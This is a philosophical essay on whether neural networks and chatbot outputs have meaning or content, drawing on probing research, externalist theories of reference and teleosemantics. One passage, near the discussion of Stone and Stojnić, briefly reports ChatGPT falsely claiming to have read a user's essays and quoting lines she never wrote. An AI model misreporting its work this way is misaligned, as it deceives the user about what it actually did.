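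Tehenan and colleagues also examined how the relations combine. If the model represents space, the direction for "above and right" in its activations should be close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". The average angle between the combined direction and the sum was about 6 degrees after they reduced the activations to three dimensions, but about 67 degrees in the full set of activations. Unrelated directions in such a large space would usually be nearly at right angles, so 67 degrees still suggests some relation, but the close match depends heavily on the reduction. Tehenan and colleagues also report that pushing the activations along these directions steers the model, which they take as evidence that the model uses them.

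### Harding's three tests

Researchers who follow this method must still decide when a result justifies calling something a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a test for each of the three criteria mentioned earlier: information, use and misrepresentation.

For information, the test is a probe that succeeds on new inputs. The quantity behind it is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about a property Z:

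I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half of all applicants have low incomes, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average error on new applicants, measured in the same units, is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about income. They may carry more, which a better probe might find. A failed probe therefore does not show that the information is missing, as the problem with "black" and "white" illustrates.

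To test for use, researchers apply an intervention that Harding calls "ablate". They change the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same results as before. If the network uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent of the time. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the split should move towards 50–50. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably disturbed something else.

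Researchers can test for misrepresentation by finding a mistake and correcting it. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb edits the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the suspicion was right.

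Othello-GPT does well on the tests for information and use. When researchers edited its internal states, it also predicted moves that were wrong for the real game. This meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the misrepresentation criterion, which requires that researchers can predictably cause a mistake. Harding's test would start with a game in which the network made a mistake without intervention. Such games are rare, because only one in 10,000 of the network's predictions is an illegal move.

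SmartCredit would be harder to test. To show that it uses income, the bank would have to change the information about income without changing the information about district. Harding allows that when two properties are too closely correlated for researchers to separate, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. She describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

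### Two objections from 2025

Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly wrong map, like the one of Toronto, can still be useful to a driver. And someone who always holds a perfect map the wrong way round will get lost every time, but is still using a map. So a system's success depends on how it uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is correct.

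This is a problem for Harding's test. Suppose one state in SmartCredit tracks income, but the later layers mistakenly treat high incomes as a bad sign. If the state were wrong about Lucie, correcting it could make her score worse, and the test would miss the error. Mistakes in the output are therefore an unreliable way to find mistakes in the representation.

Yetman's other objection is that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two places in the city. If we can say only that the owner represents the streets for that one trip, we lose most of the explanation. Yetman asks instead whether the state plays a causal part in reliable behaviour related to the feature, across the range of tasks where the feature matters.

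Harding fixes the task in advance to avoid the question of whether language models represent the outside world at all. Every experiment also needs some task. But Yetman's standard is better for claims about what a state represents in general, and researchers can come closer to meeting it by repeating an intervention on several tasks. They cannot do this with Othello-GPT, because it only predicts moves.

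### Maps, colours and places

The evidence so far has mostly matched single states with single properties, but a structural correspondence matches a whole arrangement. It maps internal states to things outside the network so that if two states stand in a given relation, the things they map to stand in a matching relation. On a road map, for example, dots that are close together stand for towns that are close together. The two relations need not be of the same kind. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong connections, so connection strength corresponds to the distance between spots.

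Language models trained only on text show something similar for colour. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words against a standard chart of how people see colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

In a related experiment, which Yetman recounts, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use such an arrangement. They showed a GPT model 60 examples pairing colour names with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. The figure was 36 percent when they changed all the pairings systematically, keeping the relations between colours the same, but only 13 percent when they shuffled the pairings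 at random. The model's success therefore depended on the relations between colours and not on remembering particular pairs.

For space and time, Williams cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to recover the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from the activations of the Llama-2 and Pythia language models. An event that happened between two others also tended to fall between them along a particular direction in the activations.

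### Why a mapping is not enough

The standard objection is that structural correspondences are too easy to find. Any three activation patterns from SmartCredit can be paired with three mountains, and one pattern can be said to "outrank" another whenever its mountain is taller. The patterns then mirror the order of the mountains' heights perfectly, but only because "outranks" was defined by those heights. The same method works for any set of patterns and any equally large set of things. If correspondence were enough for content, every network would represent almost everything.

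Requiring a natural relation, such as distance between activations, rules out the mountain example but not coincidental matches. Williams imagines that distances between patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude from this that the frog represents asteroids.

The usual reply is that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it. Williams, following Shea, requires both that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relation and that its success depend on how well that relation matches the one outside. Slight differences in colour between a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in the person's surroundings, but they would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The frog's brain may well respond to distances between its patterns, but a match with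 the asteroids doesn't help the frog catch flies.

There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between their activations. Williams describes a 2024 experiment in which Merullo and colleagues studied how models name capital cities. At certain layers, a model added a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changed its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries, the answer often shifted towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China. The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so adding this list is at best part of how the models name capitals.

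It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world. People use the words "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that reflect how the colours look. A model might therefore succeed by matching these patterns, and match the colours only as a side effect. Patel and Pavlick's result does not rule this out, because their model could have relied on relations between colour names in text.

### How much of the view is internalist

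Probing depends on information from outside the network, because someone has to label the probe's training examples. For Othello-GPT, the labels came from a program that followed the moves according to the rules, and for SmartCredit they would come from applicants' files. Internalism could still be true, because the labels might only help researchers find content that is already there, as a passport helps a border guard find out someone's nationality. But the words "income" and "disc" come from the labels, which leaves open whether anything in the network makes them the right words.

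A party game could copy the rules of Othello exactly, with 64 chairs in place of the squares and sitting and standing guests in place of black and white discs. Players would take turns naming a chair. The records of the two games could be identical, so training could produce identical networks, and every probe and intervention would work equally well for the discs and the guests. An internalist has to say that both networks represent the structure the games share: 64 positions, three possible conditions for each, and a pattern of which positions are in line. That is a lot to recover from a list of moves, and it may be all the content there is, but it isn't enough to make the network's states about discs rather than guests.

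Appealing to exploitation moves the view further from strict internalism. Researchers can check whether a network is sensitive to an internal relation without looking outside the network, but exploitation also involves success at a task, which Williams accepts depends on the system's surroundings and on what people ask it to do. So the best reply to the triviality objection relies on facts outside the weights and activations.

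Many people who do this research can accept that, because they never claimed that the internal facts were enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call knowledge of a network's internal mechanisms "necessary" for understanding its behaviour. They also say that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, and that every tool relies on assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, which researchers train to separate overlapping features, rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. An externalist such as Cappelen or Dever could agree with all this and still say that SmartCredit's states are about income only because of the people who labelled the old credit cases and the bank that uses the score.

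## The view that labels, purpose and community fix content

Cappelen and Dever think that looking for content inside a network is the same mistake as looking for value inside money. They imagine an investigator who collects dollar bills, krone coins and gold doubloons to find out what makes them valuable. The investigator examines the atoms, then the molecules, then the threads in the bills and the ridges on the coins, but finds no answer at any level. A dollar bill is worth a dollar only because of how people treat it. Even if human practices consist of nothing but particles in motion, an explanation of the bill's value has to mention those practices.

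Similarly, Cappelen and Dever argue that SmartCredit's output is about credit because of how the network relates to people, chiefly those who labelled its training cases and those who use its scores. The analogy works well for the output, which the bank treats as a credit score much as a shop treats a banknote as money. It works less well for a number such as 13,483 in the middle of the network, which nobody at the bank uses for anything, and they do not extend their theory to such numbers.

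The simplest theory of this kind is that an output means whatever the designer wants it to mean. Cappelen and Dever test this idea on StopSignDetector, an imaginary network for self-driving cars that turns on a red light when there is a stop sign ahead. A programmer decides that the light will indicate giraffes from now on, but changes nothing in the code. It would be strange to conclude that the car now has a very bad giraffe detector, so something other than a private decision must connect the light to stop signs.

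### From naming to later use

Cappelen and Dever start from the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who then use the name with other people, and so on. Someone far along such a chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist. The speaker need not remember where the name came from or be able to tell Feynman from other physicists.

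The chain begins when someone ties a name to a thing, by pointing at it or describing it. It continues as long as each new speaker intends to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Kripke's example of a break is someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The account is externalist because a complete examination of a speaker's brain would not reveal who was at the start of the chain.

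SmartCredit fits Kripke's account badly. It has never pointed at anything or picked anything out by a description, so nothing in its history looks like a baptism. It also has no intention to use "high risk" as its programmers do, so it can't have inherited the term from them as Kripke describes.

Cappelen and Dever think the problem lies in the account rather than the network. They argue that philosophers developed their theories by observing human beings, and built in details that are true of humans but not essential to content. Their remedy, "anthropocentric abstraction", is to redescribe the human case in more general terms until the description could also apply to very different things. It is hard to know how general the description should be. A theory on which content requires only some relation or other to the environment would be too general, because it would apply to a sock as well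 as to SmartCredit.

### Anchoring

For this part of their theory, Cappelen and Dever simplify SmartCredit's output to a verdict of "high risk" or "low risk", with a probability attached. In what they call anchoring, training takes the place of Kripke's baptism. The programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk" and correct the network against those labels. After enough corrections, the output "high risk" stands for being high risk, because that is the property the programmers trained the network against.

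The direction of the corrections matters too. If the program had adjusted the weights to move the verdicts away from the labels, the network would have learned to print "high risk" for safe applicants, and Cappelen and Dever think its content would have been reversed as well. Training would therefore settle which of two opposite readings is correct, which the voltages in an electronic gate could not do. Anchoring also allows for mistakes, because a network anchored to high risk is wrong about every safe applicant it flags, even if it flags all similar applicants the same way.

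A verdict must also be about someone. Cappelen and Dever use an idea from another philosopher of language, Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. SmartCredit's verdict is about Lucie because most of the important information the system received came from her. If her file had wrongly included another customer's late payment, the verdict would still be about Lucie, though partly based on misinformation.

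Evans also described how the main source can change. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. As they learn more about this man, "Turnip" gradually comes to refer to the newcomer instead. By the same reasoning, if the bank kept adding another person's records to Lucie's file, the verdict could come to be about that person.

### Wrong labels and invented applicants

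Labels can leave it unclear which property a network was trained against. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who uses the bank's records to label people who defaulted "high risk" and people who repaid "low risk". Among thousands of cases, Pat mistakenly labels three people who repaid, A, B and C, "high risk". Has Pat trained the network against the property of being high risk, or the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C?

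If the output stands for whatever all the cases with the same label actually have in common, it can't stand for high risk, because A, B and C were given that label by mistake and were not high risk. Those three clerical errors would be enough to bring back the disjunction problem. If the output stands for what Pat meant the label to indicate, the errors don't change what it stands for.

Pat then runs out of real cases and invents some, using her financial knowledge to decide which of these fictional people would default. Since they do not exist, there is no fact about whether they are high risk. The ones labelled "high risk" have in common that Pat thinks such people would be high risk. So a rule based on what the cases share would make the network's output partly about Pat's opinions, while a rule based on her intention would again make it about risk.

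Both cases favour the labeller's intention, although Cappelen and Dever leave the choice open. But relying on intention alone brings back the giraffe problem. Suppose Pat means her label to mark dishonest applicants, but unknowingly applies it to everyone who went to a rival school. The network will learn to detect the school. Saying that it represents dishonesty but is nearly always wrong is hardly better than calling the red light a bad giraffe detector. A more plausible rule would require the labeller to intend to mark a property and the labels to track it reasonably well. The theory sets no threshold for this, so some cases will have no clear answer.

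Lucie's own case may be one of them. In the original story, SmartCredit learned from scores given by human assessors, not from records of who defaulted. Suppose the assessors meant to judge creditworthiness but habitually marked people down for living in certain districts. If their intention decides the content, SmartCredit's low scores for those districts are mistakes about creditworthiness. If the content depends on what the assessors' scores actually tracked, the same outputs may be accurate reports of what an assessor would have said. On the first view, Lucie could complain that her score is false, and on the second, that the bank is measuring the wrong thing.

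### Can the scoring rule change the content?

The program also needs a way to measure how far a probability is from the label. One common measure, the Brier score, subtracts the network's probability for each of the two classes from the right answer (1 for the applicant's actual class and 0 for the other), squares the differences and adds them. If the network gives a high-risk applicant a 0.01 probability of being high risk, the score is (1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)², or 1.9602. Another common measure, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Lower scores are better on both.

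| Probability of "high risk" given to a high-risk applicant | Brier score, both classes | Log loss, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

Lowering the probability given to the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the Brier score less than 2 percent worse but the log loss 50 percent worse. Training on log loss therefore discourages confident mistakes much more strongly than training on the Brier score.

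Cappelen and Dever argue that this difference could affect content. Suppose SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. Its output might stand for being high risk, or for the disjunctive property of being either a bitcoin speculator or high risk. They consider two theories of content. On one, the output stands for the simplest property that reliably gives a low Brier score against the labels. The other uses log loss instead. They suppose that the Brier version selects "high risk" and the log-loss version selects the disjunctive property.

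This is only a supposition, and the mathematics gives some reason to doubt it. Let p be the true chance that a certain kind of applicant is high risk, and q the probability that the network gives. The expected Brier score is

2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

which is larger than its lowest possible value by exactly 2(q − p)². It is therefore lowest when q equals p. The expected log loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

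and this is lowest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which also means that q equals p. So a network that could give every kind of applicant the true probability would do best with the same outputs under both measures. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that the choice of measure makes no difference to a network that gets everything right. In fact a network can be much less impressive than that. It can be unsure about every single applicant, as long as its probabilities are accurate.

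Training with the Brier score and training with log loss can lead to different estimates when a network cannot reach the true probabilities, perhaps because it has too few units. Suppose half the applicants are speculators, with a true risk of 20 percent, and the rest are ordinary applicants, with a true risk of 10 percent. Suppose also that the network can learn only two solutions. In the first, it is right about ordinary applicants but gives speculators 1 percent. In the second, it is right about speculators but gives ordinary applicants 40 percent. The first solution adds 0.072 to the expected Brier score for each speculator, while the second adds 0.18 for each ordinary applicant, so Brier training favours the first. With log loss, the added penalties are 0.186 and 0.098, so training favours the second.

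Every real network makes some mistakes, so the measure can affect what a network does. But the difference is only in which mistakes it makes, and two devices can make different mistakes about the same thing. A thermometer that reads too high in winter and one that reads too low in summer both represent temperature. Taken literally, their rule also could not select the disjunctive property, because it compares each property with the labels, and "high risk" fits correct labels for high risk perfectly on either measure. To select the disjunctive property, the rule would have to compare properties with the network's own outputs instead.

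Cappelen and Dever have a better example of scoring that changes content. A bank trains a network to predict defaults, then realises that some defaults cost far more than others and starts correcting the network according to how much money each verdict loses. If a default means losing the whole sum, a $500,000 loan with a 2 percent chance of default has an expected loss of $10,000, while a $5,000 loan with a 40 percent chance has an expected loss of only $2,000. The old network would flag the small loan, and the new one would flag the large one. The new network makes more mistakes if it is judged as a default detector, but Cappelen and Dever argue that it now detects costly defaults instead, and by that standard it may well make fewer mistakes.

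Here the bank has given the network a different target, so even a network that had every probability right would have to change its outputs. That is a much better reason to say that the content has changed than a switch between two ways of measuring distance from the same target.

### Whose knowledge and whose purpose

To choose among all these rules, Cappelen and Dever adapt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's principle that we should interpret people in the way that gives them the most knowledge, not the most true beliefs. Williamson imagines a man, Alex, who believes he can read people's characters from their faces. Alex looks at a woman, Bea, and draws several conclusions about her, all of them wrong. By coincidence, they are all true of a stranger in New Zealand. When Alex says "she", he still means Bea. Williamson's explanation is that Alex knows something about Bea, since he can see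 that she is in front of him, but knows nothing about the stranger.

For AI systems, Cappelen and Dever change whose knowledge counts. They choose the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to the interpreters, the people who use the output. Their reason is that people attribute content to AI systems largely to learn things from them.

Purpose enters the theory here, because what people can learn from an output depends on their circumstances and plans. The disjunctive reading makes many more of SmartCredit's verdicts true if a large share of applicants speculate in bitcoin, but "high risk" is more informative if hardly any do.

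The bank's lending policy can also affect how SmartCredit's output should be read. Suppose Simon speculates in bitcoin and Lucie does not. If the bank never lends to speculators, it only has Lucie's application left to decide. Cappelen and Dever say that "high risk" would give the bank a good reason to refuse her, while "speculator or high risk" would not, so the policy favours reading the output as "high risk". If the bank does lend to speculators, it must decide about Simon too. The bank can't tell from either reading whether to lend to him, because SmartCredit is unreliable about speculators' risk. But the disjunctive reading at least gives the bank some knowledge about which group he belongs to, which counts in favour of that reading.

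Their conclusion about the first bank is doubtful. A bank that refuses speculators and high-risk applicants has good reason to refuse anyone who is one or the other. If it also knows that Lucie is not a speculator, it can infer from the verdict that she is one or the other that she is high risk. The example therefore does not show that the bank's policy favours one reading, although people with different plans can learn different things from the same output.

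One objection to this view is that it makes content vary with the user. A bank's mortgage department might refuse speculators while its credit card department accepts them. If both departments receive the same verdict about Simon at the same time, it could be false for one and true for the other.

Cappelen and Dever accept that what an AI system is about can vary with the interpreter's aims, and give an example where they find this natural. A system that reports on the American economy comes to rely mainly on data from California, and its predictions become more accurate for California than for the country. Whether its report that "the economy is doing great" is about California or the United States may depend on whether its users care more about precise or general knowledge. They also suspect that many such questions have no answer yet, and that communities of speakers will decide them as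 people get used to living with these systems.

Their analogy with money supports only part of this. A krone coin buys coffee in Oslo but not in Ohio, so its value varies with the community. But its value does not change whenever its owner makes new plans. If content depended on each user's aims, the bank could make a false verdict about Simon true by rewriting its lending policy, even if nothing about Simon had changed. It would be better to let only established, shared uses fix content. This fits their remark about communities of speakers, but it is a different principle from maximising each interpreter's knowledge.

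The most useful interpretation may not be the true one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, likewise advise users to pick the interpretation from which they can expect to learn the most. But they regard this as choosing a helpful pretence, and say they do not see what justifies the stronger claim that the output really has that meaning. The principle of maximising knowledge does not resolve this objection, because it is a method for choosing among theories of content on the assumption that the output has content, which they dispute.

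### What a written purpose could fix

Cappelen and Dever mention that an AI system's purpose might come from its designers, from whatever helps the system survive, or from the joint activity of the system and its users. Some designers now publish their purposes. OpenAI, for example, first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. The document describes how the company wants its models to behave, which includes being honest, avoiding harm and paying attention to what users intend.

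A document like this cannot by itself give an output its meaning, just as the programmer could not make the red light mean "giraffe" by deciding that it did. But if OpenAI uses the Spec to decide which answers to reward, the Spec shapes the model through training, much as Pat's idea of risk shaped her labels. Even then, aims such as honesty and avoiding harm are too broad to help much in deciding whether an output means "high risk" or "high risk or a bitcoin speculator".

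The Spec is better suited to defining what counts as a failure. Checking a chatbot's honesty requires treating its sentences as true or false, which presupposes that they already have meaning. If a model answers that Madrid is the capital of Portugal, the answer can be false or misleading only if "Madrid" refers to Madrid. Stone and Stojnić (2026) make this point in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* about an earlier paper by Ouyang and colleagues, who wanted language models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

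The bank built SmartCredit for one job, but people use a general chatbot for thousands of jobs that its designers never thought about, and the designers ask it to follow what those users intend. So if purpose fixes the content of a chatbot's outputs, users' purposes mostly fix it, and the objection about variation between users becomes more serious.

### Words that already mean something

A chatbot's outputs, unlike the red light, look like sentences of a language people already speak. Cappelen and Dever show how much this can matter with SkinVision, an app that assesses photographs of moles. They imagine that a programmer changes its message from "Malignancy chance = 73%" to "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" and changes nothing else. The training still ties the result to malignant moles, but the words on the screen are about murder. Perhaps the app is best described as still detecting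 malignancy while displaying a false or unfounded accusation.

With language models, content has to come mostly from the words. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, and nobody labels cases of Madrid or of high risk for it to match. The meaning also can't come from designers in the ordinary way. Stone and Stojnić point out that the people who built an automatic sign at a railway station decided which words would report which facts, but no engineer made such decisions about a chatbot's sentences.

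Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may get their reference from the community whose text it learned from. They compare ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a student in a logic class who texts the same sentence. The trail has no meaning of its own, but Luke has written something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

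The difference is that Luke picked up Peano's name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence in a short article. He would have no experience of Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his only real belief about him would be wrong, but his message would still be about Peano.

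Two examples from the philosopher Hilary Putnam extend the point beyond names. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if someone points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have made a mistake. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because they defer to people who know the difference. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" and still have been talking about different liquids, because each community had learned the word in contact with its own liquid.

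Suppose that a language model learns from the same sentence as Luke and produces it again. A common objection is that the model has only received strings of symbols, and the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings in its training data have histories that connect them to people and things, even if the model has no access to those histories. They think what matters is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Its ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does, though they do not claim to have proved it. Unlike Cappelen and Dever, they think the standard externalist accounts might apply to language models with little change.

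The difficulty for this view is that reference may depend on a speaker's intentions. On Kripke's account, people inherit a name only if they intend to use it as others do, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam similarly required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else. It also suggests that an inherited causal link may not be enough unless the system has acquired, through learning or selection, functions that involve the world. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention required for reference must be very slight, since ordinary speakers are hardly aware of having one.

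### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models lack even slight intentions. They begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners have every reason to take "bat" in the sense that would make her sentence true. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention helps to determine what her word meant.

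They then argue that all words depend on intentions in this way, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something has to settle which one a speaker is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. The intention can be unconscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them explains why she used the word.

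They argue that a language model has nothing like this. Before the model processes text, its software breaks the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, and the word "bat" gets the same number for both kinds of bat. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, and the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans without any indication of what its numbers stand for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the idea that a name refers to the main source of the information associated with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer were the main source of what a model had learned about the name, then a model reporting some other Muhammad's credit score would be talking about the boxer.

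Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the outputs still seem meaningful because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that bats can, readers take "bats" to mean the animals because only this makes the answer relevant. People can gain knowledge this way even though the output itself means nothing.

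A photocopier seems to be a counterexample, because its copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald have suggested that language models might be similar. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the meaning of a text that Carson wrote, while a language model produces new text. They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning.

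That conclusion may be right, but it damages Mandelkern and Linzen's view less than it appears to. Externalists already believe that two speakers can be alike inside and mean different things, as people on Earth and Twin Earth do by "water", so they can say that the same weights would produce English sentences in one community and sentences of the other language in the other. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to find the words' meaning in the weights.

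### Meaning without intention

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack the intention to communicate, but deny that words need it to have meaning. For example, a doctor might accidentally text a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The message had a public meaning that the doctor never intended the nurse to receive.

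They also discuss slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and has then used the word "bat" despite intending "racket". According to psychological models of speech, a speaker's brain activates several related words at once and sometimes selects the wrong one. On their view, a speaker has used a particular word if the entry selected from their mental vocabulary connects, through a chain of earlier speakers, to the coining of that word. For example, the "racket" used in tennis and the "racket" that means a noise are different words with the same spelling, because the first goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

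This account can also explain Sita's mistake about the bat. She selected the word for the animal, so she said something false, and we can explain this without appealing to her intention. The two theories disagree about the slip of the tongue, which Stone and Stojnić describe more naturally.

To apply the account to a chatbot, they need something that plays the part of a selected word, and they point to how a transformer processes text. A token starts with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, but the layers change those numbers according to the surrounding text, so "racket" can have different activations in a sentence about tennis and in one about noise. The claim that both kinds of bat share one encoding is therefore true only of the input. Researchers could use probes and interventions to investigate whether the later patterns work like separate words. The community view thus depends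 more on a network's insides than the banknote example suggests.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that people who criticise chatbots rely on the chatbots' outputs being meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it had read every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. To call these claims false, a critic has to give the sentences their ordinary meaning. But this argument is weaker than the one from slips of the tongue, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye can make the same criticism using ersatz meaning, by saying that ChatGPT's replies were false on their most natural interpretation.

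Users' impressions do not settle the matter either. In later work, Cappelen and Dever argue that people soon lose the impression that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, is a real partner in conversation, but that with current models the impression lasts. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that better performance might only make an illusion more convincing. In the same later work, Cappelen and Dever claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with its own beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this does not explain what ChatGPT's intentions to communicate would be, and they think its words can be meaningful even if it is not such an agent.

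The doctor and the person who says "tennis bat" are ordinary speakers who usually mean what they say. Their cases show that a word can keep its public meaning when the intention behind it goes wrong, but not that it can do so when there has never been any intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can therefore still hold that a chatbot is more like the ants. But the ants' trail resembles English by accident, while a chatbot produces "Madrid" because of how millions of people have used the word to talk about Madrid. This is a good reason to think that the word in its output still refers to the city. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the activations that led to the output, because they are not words in anyone's language.

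## The view that content comes from what training selected for

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, to do. Biologists readily describe some states of a frog's brain as detecting flies, and it seems natural to say that a frog has made a mistake when it snaps at something inedible. Yet nobody designed the frog, labelled examples for it or uses it as a tool, and its brain states, like those in the middle of a neural network, are not words in anyone's language. If teleosemantics works for frogs, it might also work for these network states, with training in place of evolution.

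### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics borrows its notion of function from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the usual explanation, which is that animals still have hearts because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A diseased heart has the same function but performs it badly, and nobody had to set the standard it fails to meet.

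When something small and dark moves past a frog, a state in its brain makes it shoot out its tongue. Where frogs evolved, such things were usually flies, and frogs that caught them lived to breed. Suppose the state's function is therefore to guide the tongue to flies. If the frog snaps at a passing black bead, the state has misrepresented the bead as a fly. Beads set off the state just as flies do, but catching beads never helped a frog. This difference in what selection favored is supposed to solve the disjunction problem by making the content *fly* rather than *fly or bead*.

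A state can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal may do better with many false alarms about predators than with one missed predator. The alarm state still represents predators, because the few times it was right explain why the animal has it.

The founders of teleosemantics disagree about which part of this history matters. For Fred Dretske, as Landau and Keren explain, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. For Karen Neander, as Collier explains in *Seeing Past Causes*, a state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports her conclusion that the relevant states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. On that reading, a toad that snaps at a bead has represented it correctly, even though the bead isn't food.

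Ruth Millikan explains a state's content by looking at what uses the state. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates her approach with a monkey's alarm call. One monkey calls and another responds, and the call's content is the circumstance in which that response would help the second monkey survive. By the same reasoning, the frog's state is about food, because snapping at something helps only if the frog can eat it.

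### Learning as a source of functions

A network has no ancestors, so it needs another source of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most supporters of these theories already allow functions to come from natural selection or a similar process. Nicholas Shea has developed this idea furthest, and Williams applies his theory to language models.

Shea describes three processes that can stabilise a behaviour. Natural selection can spread it through a population, as when frogs that catch flies have more offspring. The behaviour can also persist by helping an individual organism survive, since an animal that finds food lives to go on finding it. Finally, an organism can learn from feedback, repeating what brought good results. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. On this account, anything without such a history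 would at first have no settled content. One example is the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imagined chance duplicate of a human being.

Natural selection does not apply to SmartCredit, and persistence is of little help. A bank might keep a successful network in service and retire a poor one, but this would preserve all the successful network's weights together and would not explain any particular weight. Learning from feedback is more promising, because gradient descent, the training procedure described earlier, adjusts each weight separately.

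Suppose a unit just before the output has an activation h of 2, its weight w to the output is 0.5, and the right output t is 3. If we ignore the other units, the network's output is wh, or 1, and its error is (wh − t)², or 4. Calculus gives the rate at which the error would change if the weight rose:

2h(wh − t) = 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8

The rate is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. The program multiplies 8 by a small number called the learning rate, say 0.01, and adds the result, 0.08, to the weight, which becomes 0.58. The output is now 1.16 and the error has fallen to about 3.39. The corresponding rate for the activation, 2w(wh − t), is −2, so the program also adjusts the weights that feed the unit to make its activation higher on similar inputs.

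This fits Shea's description of learning quite closely. The behaviour is the unit's tendency to activate strongly for certain inputs and push the output in a certain direction. The error is the feedback, and the changes to the weights on both sides of the unit are the reinforcement. After millions of cases, the unit activates strongly for those inputs because doing so reduced the error, much as frogs snap at dark specks because doing so got them fed.

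### Selection without a population

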